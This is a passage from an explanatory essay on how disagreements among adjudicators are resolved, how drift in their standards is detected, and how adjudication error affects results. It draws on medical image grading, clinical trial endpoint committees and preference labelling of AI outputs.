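Discussion does better in studies of medical images and recordings. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Individually, they had found 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus classed as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their original grades found 88%, and discussion added the remaining 12%.

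These figures treat the consensus as the correct answer, so discussion was bound to score higher. Better evidence that it helped is that the specialists found mistakes that one person can point out to another. They noticed that specks of dust on the lens looked like microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and that the same specks recurred in many photographs. They also discovered that some of them had been using the wrong distance when checking for damage near the centre of the retina.

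The specialists also agreed on finer definitions where the official grades were unclear. These definitions could be private conventions, like those of the physician pairs, that another panel would not share. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared an in-person panel with four panels that worked remotely through a web tool. Kappa between each remote panel's grades and the in-person grades was between 0.92 and 0.96, so in this case agreement did extend across panels. But discussion may account for only part of this agreement. In Krause's study, the specialists' majority grades before any discussion already matched their final consensus with a weighted kappa of 0.91.

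Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, designed a procedure to limit social influence in discussion. In early face-to-face sessions, they had seen experts defer to the most dominant member or the one who seemed most experienced. In the main study, 36 experts in panels of three therefore worked online, in writing and under pseudonyms. They classified each 30-second segment of overnight recordings into one of five stages of sleep. Panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed cases. They had to cite a rule for each verdict and state how far the recording met that rule's criteria.

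The experts initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 cases. After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained, which suggests that the procedure did not force agreement. "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective," one participant wrote. The written reasons showed that disputes about whether slow brain waves were present were especially likely to last, so whoever maintains the rules could start there. Review also mattered clinically, changing the share of sleep classed as rapid-eye-movement sleep by between −7.5% and +1.4%. But each recording had only one panel, so the study doesn't rule out the illusion that the paired physicians produced.

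A later experiment, reported in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), tested whether experts' reasons can persuade people outside the panel. Ten less specialised eye-care professionals labelled 36 difficult photographs and learned which answers were wrong. Those who also read the specialists' written discussions of the photographs strongly agreed that they understood the reasoning in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 18% for those who saw only the answers. On 36 new photographs, the discussion readers' accuracy improved for one of four diseases, a blocked retinal artery, from 83% to 93%. The answer key came from the same specialists, so the improvement shows that the readers learned the panel's standard, which may not have been correct.

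The studies differ in both what the adjudicators judged and how they discussed it. The paired physicians made overall judgements about cause and quality, and each talked directly with one partner, face to face or otherwise. The eye and sleep experts used written definitions to look for particular visible features. The type of question probably matters more than the format of the discussion, because Ali's remote panels reached nearly the same grades as the panel that met in person. Discussion should help adjudicators of AI outputs when they disagree about whether a program fails on an empty file, since one of them can run it. If they disagree about whether an answer is kind enough, they may only learn each other's tastes.

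### What happens to a correct minority

Each way of combining verdicts gives an adjudicator who is right, but outnumbered, a different chance of prevailing.

| Method | The correct minority can win if | It loses if |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Never | Always |
| Third reader | The first two readers split and the third agrees with the correct one | The first two are both wrong, or the third is |
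| Discussion | It can show the others what they missed | It gives way to a confident or senior colleague |
| Weighting by reliability | Its members have good records | Its members often differ from the rest |

Majority voting often overrules a lone adjudicator who is right. When three average physicians from Forster's study judge a true adverse event independently, the majority misses it 30% of the time, and in five out of six of those misses, one physician had said yes. When only one of the three says yes, there is still a 39% chance that the case is an adverse event. A developer who reviews dangerous outputs therefore has good reason to hold any output that even one of three adjudicators calls harmful for a second review. With these physicians, that rule would send about 30% of all cases to a second review.

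Calling a third reader only for split verdicts saves work. If the third reader votes without seeing the earlier verdicts, the result is identical to a majority of three, but only about 37% of cases need a third reader at these error rates. However, for 13% of true events, both of the first two physicians miss the event and nobody else opens the file. PURSUIT's committee guarded against this by re-reading a sample of the agreed cases. A senior third reader who sees both opinions is closer to choosing between them than to casting an independent vote. MOST's full committee chose one of the two opinions in 85.9% of disputes.

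Discussion can let a correct minority prevail, as it apparently did in the 12% of cases that Krause's specialists would have got wrong by voting. It can also make assessors' errors more correlated, which can leave a panel slightly less accurate even when every assessor improves. Kahan and colleagues considered assessors who each err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.50 between their errors. A majority of three is then wrong about 18.4% of the time. If discussion lowers each assessor's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong about 19.0% of the time.

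Weighting adjudicators' verdicts by their estimated accuracy can let one person outvote two. In Forster's study, reviewer 12 had an estimated sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.94, while reviewers 5 and 7 each missed at least 60% of events. If reviewer 12 says an adverse event occurred and the other two say no, a majority vote records no event. The individual estimates instead give about an 85% probability that one occurred, because a no from someone who usually says no is weak evidence.

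Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this idea to the preference labels that train language models. Their method is a form of latent class analysis with three possible answers for each pair of outputs: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. It estimates how often each labeller gives each answer when each of the three is true, and averages the rates of correct answers into a reliability score. The method drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. It gives each remaining pair a training weight

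$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where $H$ measures how evenly the reliability-weighted votes divide, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable labellers, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Ordinary training treats the two alike.

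The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% on one dataset, which had 227 labellers, and to 32% on the other. The researchers trained two small language models with three existing methods, with and without the new weighting. Of the 36 benchmark scores, 32 were higher with the weighting. In one typical comparison, a model's success rate on difficult user requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

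It is less clear whether the method works by identifying reliable labellers. The second dataset doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated all the labels stored first as one person's, all those stored second as another's, and so on. The scores improved anyway. The method may have picked up real differences between the positions, as the researchers argue, or the benefit may come mainly from discarding disputed pairs. In the comparison above, just removing the pairs labellers said they were least confident about achieved about half the gain, raising the score to 45.2%. The benchmarks also test the trained model, so they can't show whether the inferred labels were correct.

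Some of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a poor score can reflect a lack of data. A more serious risk is that the method penalises a minority with specialist knowledge. If two tax accountants among 50 labellers keep rejecting friendly answers that contain mistakes, the method will give their votes less weight because they often disagree with everyone else, and it will do so on exactly the questions they know most about. Forster and colleagues suggest calibrating reviewers against a training set before selecting them. For AI outputs, that set could include answers with errors already confirmed against the tax code, so that the accountants' scores depend on the code rather than on the other 48 labellers.

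## Detecting drift in adjudicators' standards

Weighting adjudicators by their estimated accuracy treats that accuracy as fixed. But trials and labelling projects can run for years, and an adjudicator may accept in the last month what she would have rejected in the first. *Drift* is a change over time in the standard that adjudicators apply to the same kind of case. It is hard to spot in ordinary records because changes in the rules or the cases can also produce a trend in the verdicts.

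### Four reasons for a rising yes rate

Suppose a panel called 40% of flagged AI outputs harmful in spring and 50% in autumn. One adjudicator may have become much stricter. The panel may have gradually adopted an unwritten convention, for example that any answer giving a drug dose is harmful unless it mentions a doctor. Somebody may have rewritten the charter. Or the standard may have stayed the same while the outputs got worse, perhaps because the developer released a new model.

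Having the panel judge some of the spring outputs again is a more informative test for drift than measuring agreement within the panel. Agreement doesn't help much because kappa can stay the same if all the adjudicators become stricter together.

| What changed | What happens to verdicts on the old cases | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One person's standard | That person's verdicts shift and the others' don't | Analyse each adjudicator separately |
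| An unwritten convention | The whole panel shifts in the same direction | Ask for reasons and look for a rule that isn't in the charter |
| The written rules | Verdicts shift where the new wording applies | Have the panel apply the old wording again |
| The cases | Verdicts flip about equally often in each direction | Compare the old and new cases directly |

### A hospital committee that re-read its own records

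A committee at a university hospital in Maastricht reviews the records of patients who died there and decides whether their care harmed them. A specialist studies each record and presents it to the committee, which reaches a joint verdict. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had the committee judge 50 records a second time. They drew the records at random from cases reviewed between 2013 and 2015, so that members would be less likely to remember them, and blocked access to the earlier verdicts.

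The committee found harm from care in 25 of 50 records the first time and 28 the second. It found harm both times in 22, only the second time in 6, and only the first time in 3. McNemar's test, which is designed for repeated verdicts, uses only the records whose verdict changed and measures whether the changes favor one direction more than chance would explain. A split of 6 to 3 is consistent with chance (p = 0.51), so the rise from 25 to 28 is no evidence of drift. It is also only weak evidence against drift, because 50 records are too few to reveal anything but a large shift.

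The verdicts on whether the harm was preventable look more like drift. Among 23 cases with a verdict from both rounds, the committee called 17 preventable the first time and 11 the second. Seven verdicts changed from preventable to not preventable, and only one changed in the opposite direction (p = 0.07). Klein and colleagues attribute the poor consistency to the lack of a clear definition of "preventable", but a vague definition alone should produce changes in both directions. The committee had no strict rules for this question and had gained experience over the years, so it may have come to judge preventability more leniently. With only eight changed verdicts, the imbalance may also be due to chance.

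Agreement on harm between the two rounds was similar whether the same specialist presented the record both times (kappa 0.61) or a different one did (kappa 0.66), though both groups were small. Much of the inconsistency in a panel's verdicts may therefore remain even if its members stay the same.

### Little evidence from trial committees

Such measurements seem to be rare for clinical events committees. In PURSUIT, senior cardiologists re-read a sample of cases that other physicians had agreed on. In TECOS, a different committee judged the cases again more than five years later. Neither comparison can show whether any adjudicator's standard changed, because the original adjudicators didn't judge the cases a second time.

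The POINT trial tested the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel in 4,881 patients who had just had a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. It enrolled patients for more than seven years, and its adjudicators judged 467 events. Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, list among the trial's limitations that nobody resubmitted events to check whether adjudicators were consistent. The trial therefore has no data on whether their standards stayed steady.

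POINT also shows how a change in the rules can look like disagreement between people. In 2011 a new version of the protocol defined "ischemic vascular death" broadly, to include deaths from a blocked lung artery and any death without a clear non-ischemic cause. Nobody updated the form on which hospitals reported events, so site investigators couldn't choose that category, and retraining them would not have fixed this. Analysts later had to infer what the investigators would have chosen, counting only fatal strokes and heart attacks. Investigators and adjudicators agreed on 58.3% of ischemic vascular deaths, compared with 91.4% of ischemic strokes.

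Drift is a greater concern in psychiatric trials, because their results often depend on a clinician's scores from an interview. Precautions against drift are easier to find than measurements of its size. *Longer-term outcome in the prevention of psychotic disorders*, a follow-up of a trial of omega-3 supplements, used videotaped interviews about every three months to keep raters consistent. In the five depression trials in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, independent raters scored recordings of the original interviews. If the gap between the two sets of scores widened over a trial, at least one group's standard must have moved, but finding out which would require one of the groups to rescore old recordings.

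Some checks for drift cover too few cases to detect much. In *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis*, three psychiatrists met regularly to watch for drift but compared their scores on only three interviews.

### Warning limits for readers of cancer scans

Cancer trials monitor their adjudicators more systematically. Two blinded radiologists usually read each patient's scans, and a third settles disagreements by choosing one of the two readings. *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2021) analysed six trials with 1,833 patients and 17 radiologists. For 32.9% of patients, the two readers disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed.

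For each reader, the researchers calculated an *endorsement rate*, the share of that reader's disputes in which the third radiologist sided with the reader. The average is close to 50% because every dispute has one winner and one loser. Among the ten readers with more than 25 disputes each, rates ranged from 27.7% to 77.8%. Beaumont and colleagues suggest retraining readers whose rate falls below 25%. That limit should cause few false alarms, because a reader with a 50% chance of winning each dispute would win six or fewer out of 25 less than 1% of the time.

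A low endorsement rate doesn't necessarily mean a reader performed badly. Their partner may have been unusually good, and the monitors classed 74.2% of the disputes as medically justifiable differences rather than errors. A bigger weakness for detecting drift is that the rate won't change if all three radiologists become stricter together. A single figure for the whole trial can also hide a change, because a reader who wins 70% of disputes in the first year and 30% in the second may average a normal-looking 50%. Trial staff would need to calculate the rate separately for each period.

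The researchers also propose investigating a whole trial if readers disagree about the date of progression in more than half of patients, once they have read at least 50. *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?* (Beaumont and Iannessi, 2023) found that in five lung cancer trials, the share of patients with a disagreement kept rising, even after recruitment had ended. This share can rise even if readers' standards stay the same, because patients accumulate scans and one disagreement is enough to count a patient as disputed, so the proposed limit needs to be used with care. If each scan carries a steady 5% chance of a first disagreement, 14% of patients will be disputed after three scans and 40% after ten.

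In these trials, the chance of a new disagreement about the progression date tended to fall as follow-up went on. Beaumont and Iannessi warn that it can be hard to tell whether a rising disagreement rate comes from the pattern of recruitment or from readers making more mistakes. They advise caution about corrective action before half the patients have enrolled, which in trials of this size means well over 100 patients. Comparing patients who enrolled early and late after the same number of scans would make the two causes much easier to distinguish.

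### Slipping old cases back into the queue

The most direct test for drift is to give adjudicators some of their old cases again without telling them. Each repeat should look like any other case, with the original case file and no trace of the earlier verdict. Staff should leave out memorable cases, since an adjudicator who remembers her earlier verdict may repeat it and hide the drift.

The repeats also need to be a random sample of old cases. Suppose a developer worried about missed harm resubmits only outputs that the panel had called harmless. Some verdicts will change to "harmful" through ordinary inconsistency, and none can change the other way, so the panel will seem to have become stricter even if its standard hasn't changed.

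Repeats need fewer cases than a comparison of spring's outputs with autumn's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yes rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 390 fresh cases from each period. For repeats, let $a$ be the share of cases that flip from no to yes and $b$ the share that flip from yes to no. The number needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{a+b} + 0.84\sqrt{a+b-(a-b)^2}\right)^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

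If 15% of the repeated cases flip from no to yes and 5% flip from yes to no, the yes rate again rises by ten points, and $n$ is about 155. Each case is compared with itself, so differences between cases no longer add noise. With only 50 repeats, as in Maastricht, the chance of detecting this shift would be about 35%.

It is less clear that repeats save work, because adjudicators would have judged the 780 fresh cases anyway, while the 155 repeats are extra. But fresh cases, however many there are, can't show whether the panel or the outputs changed. A trial the size of POINT, with 467 events, would have had too few for two groups of 390, and 155 repeats would have added a third to its adjudicators' workload.

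Among the 155 repeats, the developer should expect about 23 flips to yes and 8 to no. With 31 flips, a split of 22 to 9 is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, so the developer could use that as a warning limit. The limit should be stricter if the test runs often, because a panel whose standard never changes, tested every month at the 5% level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

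When an alarm seems real, the developer can sort the repeated cases by the date of their original verdict to help find when the standard changed. If it changed in June, today's verdicts will differ systematically from those given before June but not from those given afterwards. The developer can then retrain the adjudicators and have them re-judge every case decided since June. Including some earlier cases, again unmarked, will show whether the retraining restored the old standard.

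That plan assumes the old standard was the right one. Adjudicators may have become stricter because they learned to notice a kind of harm they used to miss, in which case the verdicts from before June need rechecking. The developer can't tell from repeats which standard is better, and has to go back to the charter or find outside evidence, such as user complaints.

### How often people agree with themselves about AI outputs

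In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the person, and the other without. Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Random choices would match about 50% of the time.

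The figure was 73.9% when people had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The gap makes sense but could be due to chance because the sample is small. The researchers trained their reward model only on the clear preferences, which avoids the noisiest labels but leaves the model with no examples of close choices.

Three days is a short time for a standard to move, so most of this inconsistency is probably noise rather than drift, but noise makes drift harder to detect. If verdicts flip at the same 32% rate, with 21% going one way and 11% the other, detecting that ten-point shift takes about 250 repeats instead of 155. Preferences also have no natural "yes" to count, so a developer has to choose a feature, such as length, and check whether the flips tend to favour the longer answer.

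Other tasks produce steadier results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike pairs of AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. This is a loose test, since two random ratings would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time. Order should also matter less for judging similarity than for choosing a winner, so the result is only mild reassurance about order effects in preference labels. A developer who randomises the order can check for these effects directly by counting each month how often the answer shown first wins.

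Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) judged whether certain phrases in research papers were annoying. Each saw 80 hidden repeats. The first gave the same label as before to 61 of them, and the second to 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The repeats couldn't confirm a shift, because only two of that annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. When the answer of interest is rare, as harmful outputs often are, a random set of 80 repeats contains too few relevant cases. The developer can include more borderline cases, as long as it selects them using something other than the verdict being tested, such as an automated monitor's score.

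Fatigue can change verdicts within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs with known answers. Average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 workers, fewer than 1%, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second, and some of them were close to guessing for most of the session. However, naming the object in a photograph is quick and easy, and comparing long AI answers may tire people more.

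A longer project seemed to show a much larger decline. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. As the work went on, two of the students also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were labeling automatically.

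The time between labels predicted agreement best. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within one minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last label. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to exams and deadlines, which spread the later batches over more days. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and the later fall in agreement overstates any loss of care. The students never labelled a tweet twice, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

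### Labels that outlive their rules

An adjudicator who never drifts can still leave a developer with outdated labels if the standard itself changes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says to expect continuous updates. OpenAI announced a large update on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and the new version is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, and its models are now meant to adapt their style to what people prefer.

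Suppose a labeller worked from the previous version, which had a section headed "be curious". She compares two accurate answers to a question about train times. One gives only the times, and the other adds an interesting fact about the line and asks about the trip. She chooses the chattier one. Under the new version, the plain answer is better for a user who likes brief replies. Her label was correct when she made it, but a reward model trained on it today would learn a rule that the developer has dropped. If the developer mixed her labels with new ones, the difference would look like disagreement between labellers.

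Most labels would still be valid after a change like this. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions line by line and judges them similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. A label that records a factual mistake is as good as before. To find the labels that are no longer valid, the developer needs to know which rules each one depended on. It can keep track of this by storing the version of the rules and a short reason with every verdict. Without the reason, someone has to re-read the chatty answer to find out whether it won for its tone or its accuracy.

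Re-judging can also require more information than was stored with the original label. The new Spec has a section on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants. If the stored record contains only one question and two answers, an adjudicator applying the new rules has to guess, for example, whether the user likes brief replies.

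## Working out how adjudicator error changes a trial's result

A trial may still estimate the treatment's effect roughly correctly when its committee misses events, accepts false ones or changes its standard halfway through. Whether it does depends on whether the errors are differential, favouring one group, or non-differential, affecting both groups equally, as when a committee misses 15% of heart attacks on the drug and 15% on placebo. A short formula shows how each kind of error changes the result, and researchers can also check the effect in practice because several trials have counted their events twice.

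### From true rates to observed rates

Let $p$ be the share of patients who really have an event, $s$ the committee's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The committee counts the real events it accepts plus the non-events it accepts by mistake, so the rate it observes is

$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose 10% of patients on placebo and 8% on the drug have a heart attack, a risk ratio of 0.80. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99 in both groups, the committee observes

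$$q_{\text{placebo}} = 0.85 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.0940$$

$$q_{\text{drug}} = 0.85 \times 0.08 + 0.01 \times 0.92 = 0.0772$$

The observed risk ratio is 0.0772/0.0940 = 0.82, so the drug looks slightly less effective than it is. If the committee accepts only 75% of the real heart attacks in the drug group and its other error rates stay the same, the drug group's observed rate falls to 0.0692 and the ratio to 0.74. The drug then seems to prevent 26% of heart attacks when it prevents 20%. With the same uneven errors, a drug with no effect would have an observed ratio of 0.89.

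If the committee misses the same fraction of events in each group, the missed events alone don't change the ratio. False events come from patients who had no event, and the two groups have about the same number of these patients, so false events move the ratio towards 1. The effect is strong when events are rare. Lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.95 in both groups moves the ratio from 0.82 to 0.88.

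The gap between the groups shrinks by a fixed factor:

$$q_{\text{placebo}} - q_{\text{drug}} = (s + c - 1)(p_{\text{placebo}} - p_{\text{drug}})$$

Here the factor is 0.84, so a true gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.68. Error at the same rates in both arms can't reverse the expected result as long as $s + c$ is more than 1, which is true of any adjudicator who does better than guessing.

It can still change whether a trial's result is statistically significant. With 2,000 patients in each group, the true counts would be 200 heart attacks on placebo and 160 on the drug, and a standard test gives p = 0.03. The committee would count 188 and 154 on average, which gives p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

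### Trials that counted their events twice

In many trials, site investigators and a committee judged the same events, so researchers can calculate the treatment's effect from each set of verdicts. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) did this for 47 trials with 275,078 patients, all with a subjective yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, it divided the odds ratio from the site investigators' verdicts by the odds ratio from the committee's. A result below 1 means that the site investigators' verdicts made the treatment look better than the committee's did. The average result was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

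The next table gives the two estimates for individual trials. The ADVANCE figures come from Hata, Arima and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*, the POINT figures from Farrant and colleagues, and the rest from *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* Ratios below 1 favour the treatment being tested, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

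| Trial and outcome | Local verdicts | Committee's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure: main outcome | 0.92 (0.85–1.01) | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |
| ADVANCE, blood sugar: main outcome | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) | 0.90 (0.82–0.98) |
| POINT: main outcome | 0.76 (0.60–0.95) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| POINT: major bleeding | 2.58 (1.19–5.58) | 2.32 (1.10–4.87) |
| PROGRESS: stroke | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.83) |
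| SOCRATES: stroke | 0.85 (0.75–0.97) | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) |
| REVASCAT: disability | 0.50 (0.30–0.83) | 0.57 (0.35–0.95) |
| MR CLEAN: disability | 0.63 (0.45–0.86) | 0.60 (0.45–0.83) |

ADVANCE is especially useful because it ran two comparisons in the same 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. One tested blood-pressure drugs against a placebo, without the doctors knowing who was taking which. The other tested intensive against standard control of blood sugar, and the doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The doctors reported a main outcome (a heart attack, a stroke, a cardiovascular death, or damage to the kidneys or eyes) in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these and added 48 others, so its total was 13% lower than the doctors'.

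The committee's verdicts didn't change either estimate much. If doctors who believed in intensive control had played down events among their own patients, the verdicts should have reduced the apparent benefit of intensive control. Instead, it rose slightly, from 8% to 10%. In the blood-pressure comparison, the estimate moved by one point, which shifted the end of the confidence interval from just beyond "no effect" to "no effect" itself. Because the committee counted fewer events, the intervals were also slightly wider for seven of the nine outcomes in each comparison.

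POINT's committee reduced the number of patients with a main outcome from 299 to 281. It took eight off the clopidogrel group's total and ten off the placebo group's, so the estimated effect of clopidogrel hardly changed. The bleeding figures look less stable because of one patient. The committee and the doctors both counted 23 patients with major bleeding on clopidogrel, but on placebo the committee counted 10 and the doctors 9.

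According to the stroke review, adjudication in nine trials cost between about £2,700 and £135,600 per trial, and an average of £2,295 for each outcome the committee corrected.

The case against adjudication is strong for blinded trials, which supply most of the evidence. Local assessors were blinded in 35 of Ndounga Diakou's 47 trials, and the average ratio in those was again 1.00. The other 12 trials are harder to interpret. In ten of them, the committee judged only events that unblinded staff had identified, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). In the other two, events were identified for the committee independently of the unblinded staff, and the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). Ndounga Diakou and colleagues report p = 0.03 for the difference between the three groups of trials, while the stroke review reports 0.07 for what appears to be the same test.

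Only those two trials come close to comparing unblinded doctors' counts with an independent count. In the other ten, the two counts could match because both left out events the doctors never reported.

Selective publication may also make local and central assessments look closer than they are. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that only about half of the reports that claimed to use both kinds of assessment gave results from both. Among those that did, the two sets of assessors differed slightly on how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, but not on how many tumours responded.

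Even some blinded trials are exceptions. Hata and colleagues name PURSUIT, where the committee's and the doctors' verdicts gave importantly different estimates of the drug's effect. They suggest that a new heart attack is unusually hard to diagnose in someone just admitted with heart trouble.

A high rate of disagreement between assessors doesn't show whether a trial's result will change. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports a stroke trial in nine European countries where local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases. The trial tested three drugs, and none had a clear effect with either set of scores. All three estimates moved closer to 1, meaning no effect, with the central scores, and the largest shift was from 0.73 to 0.84 for metoclopramide. The central assessors may have removed some bias, or their own random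 errors may have diluted a real effect, but the intervals are so wide that chance is an equally good explanation.

### Rejected heart failure admissions

A committee can also make a trial's count worse. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared committees' verdicts with those of the trsites' doctors in seven blinded trials with 46,691 patients. Depending on the trial, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that doctors reported, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure.

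The researchers then checked how many patients later died, much as the PURSUIT team had done for disputed heart attacks. These are deaths per 100 patient-years in four of the trials:

| Trial | After a confirmed admission | After a rejected admission | No reported admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | 17.1 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| ATMOSPHERE | 15.9 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| PARAGON-HF | 9.8 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| ASTRONAUT | 36.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 |

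In the first three trials, patients whose admissions the committee had rejected died at nearly the same rate as those whose admissions it had confirmed. ASTRONAUT looks different, though its middle figure is based on only 18 deaths. The rejected admissions clearly involved sick people, but not necessarily heart failure, since patients like these are at higher risk after a hospital stay for any reason. But in PARAGON-HF, the committee attributed nearly 92% of its rejections to inadequate documents. Many of those patients may have had heart failure but too little documentation to confirm it.

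In the formula's terms, a strict committee gains specificity and loses sensitivity. If most of the events it rejects are false, the estimate moves closer to the truth. If most are real, the ratio stays about the same and the trial has fewer events. Wandel and colleagues' results for precision fit the second case. Using the doctors' verdicts instead of the committee's gave a median of 24% more statistical information for heart failure admissions, but 11% less for cardiovascular deaths.

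The treatment effects from the two sets of verdicts matched well for cardiovascular death (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) and less well for heart failure admissions (0.57). Most of the differences were small. The important exception was PARAGON-HF, a trial of the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan, whose result was borderline with the committee's verdicts but nominally positive with the doctors'. It was also nominally positive when experts rejudged the admissions under looser criteria that allowed for uncertainty.

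Novartis sponsored all seven trials, employs several of the paper's authors, and stood to gain from the more favourable reading of PARAGON-HF. That is a reason for caution about the paper's support for looser criteria, although the death rates don't depend on which criteria someone prefers.

### How much error it takes

Simulations can show how much adjudicator error it would take to change a trial's result. In *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, Godolphin, Bath and colleagues used patient data from five stroke trials, one of which they analysed as three separate populations. They started from the committees' verdicts and introduced errors that all favoured the treatment, removing real events from some treated patients and adding false ones to some control patients. They increased the errors in steps of 0.1% of participants, ran the simulation 1,000 times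 at each step, and stopped when the estimated effect differed reliably from the original.

In the five populations with yes-or-no outcomes, errors in 2.1% to 6% of participants were enough to change the result. The percentage was smaller in larger trials, because they can detect smaller shifts. Agreement between doctors and committees was a poor indicator of this problem. Across all seven populations, kappa was between 0.89 and 0.97 in the real data, and still between 0.65 and 0.85 after the researchers added enough bias to change the result.

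To study errors that affect both groups evenly, the researchers made up hypothetical trials of various sizes. In one with 5,000 patients, 1,000 events and a risk ratio of 0.82, they had to misclassify 649 events (64.9%), spread proportionately across the two groups, before the result stopped being significant. They conclude that a large blinded trial may not need an adjudication committee, but a trial without adequate blinding does.

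The conclusion is sensible, but the 2.1% is a share of all participants and the 64.9% is a share of events. The 649 events amount to 13% of the participants in that trial, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. An error affecting 2% of participants is also large when events are uncommon. In a trial of 10,000 patients, half in each group, suppose the true risks are 10% in the control group and 8% in the drug group. Misjudging 2% of patients in the drug's favour, 100 in each group, would change the count from 500 events against 400 to 600 against 300, and the risk ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

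Hróbjartsson and colleagues found bias on that scale when they compared blinded and unblinded assessors, though mostly in small trials with subjective outcomes. Godolphin and colleagues saw no sign of it in their earlier review of 15 stroke trials, where the doctors' and committees' verdicts again gave almost the same effects on average. But stroke is a well-defined outcome, and the doctors were blinded in nine of the 15 trials.

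The 64.9% is also a best case. The simulation kept the risk ratio fixed, so false events never diluted it. Before error was added, the invented trial's p-value was about 0.0004, far below the significance threshold. In the smaller trial that Kahan and colleagues simulated, random error roughly halved the chance of detecting a real effect. Random error is therefore harmless mainly in trials with more events than they need to detect the effect.

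### The dispute over PLATO

PLATO compared ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the older drug clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndromes. The adjudication committee judged that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke within a year. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92). Critics argue that adjudication decided this result, although it should have made little difference because the doctors and the committee were both meant to be blinded.

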